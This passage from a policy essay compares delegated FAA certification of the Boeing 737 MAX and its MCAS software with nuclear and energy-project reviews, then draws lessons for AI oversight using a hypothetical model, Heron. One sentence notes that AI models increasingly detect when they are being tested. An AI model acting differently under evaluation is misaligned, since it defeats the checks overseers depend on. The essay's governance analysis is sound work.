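The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Congress has long allowed it to delegate some of this work, and from 2009 a unit of Boeing employees could decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design met the agency's standards. An FAA office with fewer than 50 people oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 members. The FAA could keep any decision for itself, and this power was supposed to preserve an independent check.

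In 2012, Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Over the next few years, the FAA delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing, and it certified the first MAX in March 2017.

The aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS originally acted only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed the need for a signal from the second kind of sensor, so a single faulty sensor measuring the angle of the nose to the airflow could now activate MCAS repeatedly.

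Some FAA flight-test staff knew of this change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the change. At Boeing's request, the FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

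A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found in October 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted never presented MCAS as a complete system. Reviewers saw it in pieces that each looked minor. The panel thought FAA engineers would probably have examined it more closely if they had understood the whole system.

Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS failure within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots took more than ten in a simulator in 2012. The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 final report found that several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this result and did not pass it on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in that role had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

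In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. By then airlines were flying hundreds of these aircraft, which made grounding them far more disruptive than delaying the certificate in 2017 would have been.

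Delegation was only part of the cause. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors in the Lion Air crash, including a badly calibrated sensor and poor communication in the cockpit. A larger FAA team might also have overlooked MCAS if Boeing had sent it the same incomplete papers. But an FAA engineer who found the ten-second result would have had less reason than a Boeing employee to keep quiet about it.

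Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did, and the EU's aviation agency did its own review before letting it return to service in January 2021. A second government's review is most valuable when that government does not simply adopt the first government's conclusion.

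Congress kept delegation but tightened its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it. Managers may not interfere with these employees. Before the FAA delegates decisions about a critical system, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react, which were wrong in the MCAS assessment.

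The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay. This is hard to prevent by law while reviewers work for the company they review.

### The three cases compared

| Property | Combined energy decisions | Combined reactor licence | Boeing's work on the 737 MAX |
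|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Mostly kept, but a team can assert that alternatives need no more study | Split: is the design safe, and later, did the company build it as approved? | Nobody outside Boeing examined MCAS as a whole |
| Evidence | The contractor's figures, and an independent estimate from $100 million | The company's test results, and the NRC's inspections | Boeing's documents, without a major change |
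| Reviewer | A separate office from $300 million, the programme's own staff below that | NRC staff and an outside committee | Mostly Boeing employees |
| Timing | Before construction, with peer reviews later for large projects | Before construction, during it and before fuel loading | Key assessments came before the final version of MCAS |
| Power | Reviewers advise a senior official | The NRC can keep the reactor from starting | The FAA could refuse, but did not know what it was approving |
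| Record | A plan that explains each merger | A public list of criteria and results | A manual that left MCAS out |

The reactor licence is the best of these examples because the NRC split the old review's question into two parts and kept real power over both. Boeing's arrangement also left the regulator with full legal power, but that power did no good because the regulator lacked the evidence. The Nimrod safety case failed in a similar way when an independent adviser endorsed work it had not read.

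### Where the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI governance often borrow from these industries. Belfield proposes both release gates and an international agency modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues draw on nuclear inspection, and Feakins and colleagues on aircraft engineering.

The comparison works well for organisations and incentives. A developer's safety staff are in much the same position as the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, since the company that wants to ship the product also sets their pay. AI developers could copy the 2020 law's protections without waiting for better science. For example, they could bar managers from interfering with safety reviewers and let an outside body approve each reviewer's appointment.

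Something close to the MCAS change could also happen with Heron. Suppose an outside evaluator tests Heron when it can only suggest code, and the developer later lets it run code by itself. If the developer's product team considers this a small update, the evaluator may never hear of it. At Vogtle, the builders needed permission for such changes. Heron's shared safety case would have a similar effect if it listed the restriction to suggesting code as an assumption.

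The cable case at Vogtle also supports Charnock and colleagues' argument for putting inspectors on site. Unlike the NRC, which could delay loading the fuel, OpenAI's embedded assessors cannot delay a model's release.

### Where it fails

Engineers can write a pass mark for a pump years before they install it, because they know what the pump is for and how pumps fail. Nobody can do this reliably for a frontier model, because its developers discover some of its abilities only after training. If Heron's developer had agreed its pass marks before training began, the final check might have covered ten known dangers and missed an eleventh that appeared during training. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with pumps.

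AI models also change much faster than reactors. Ten and a half years passed between the NRC licensing Vogtle Unit 3 and allowing it to load fuel. In that time, a developer that releases a model every six weeks would release about 90. The notice period for a hearing alone would span five releases. Designs that change this fast gain little from early certification, which helps when many plants share a design for decades.

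The NRC and the FAA can also refuse to approve a reactor or an aircraft, so they do not need to persuade a company to wait. Both employ large technical staffs, though the FAA's still proved too small. American AI testers have no comparable power. Merging two reviews is less dangerous when a regulator can still refuse approval afterwards.

People in aviation also learn more from accidents than people in AI do. Investigators recovered the flight recorders from both 737 MAX crashes, several governments published their findings, and Congress changed the law within two years. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had far less time and access.

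The Energy Department's experience is the weakest guide to safety, because most of its evidence concerns money and delay. If a merged review lets a laboratory run $100 million over budget, it doesn't follow that such a review would let a dangerous model through. But the department's experience does show how people behave under deadline pressure when a reviewer can only advise, and I expect similar behavior in AI model releases.

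Phased approval suits AI better than it suits aircraft, provided that the developer keeps the weights and somebody has the authority to switch the model off. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can open it to a few users, watch what happens, and withdraw it in minutes. An airline cannot try a new flight-control system on 1% of its passengers without risking their lives, and Boeing needed 20 months to get the MAX back into American service.
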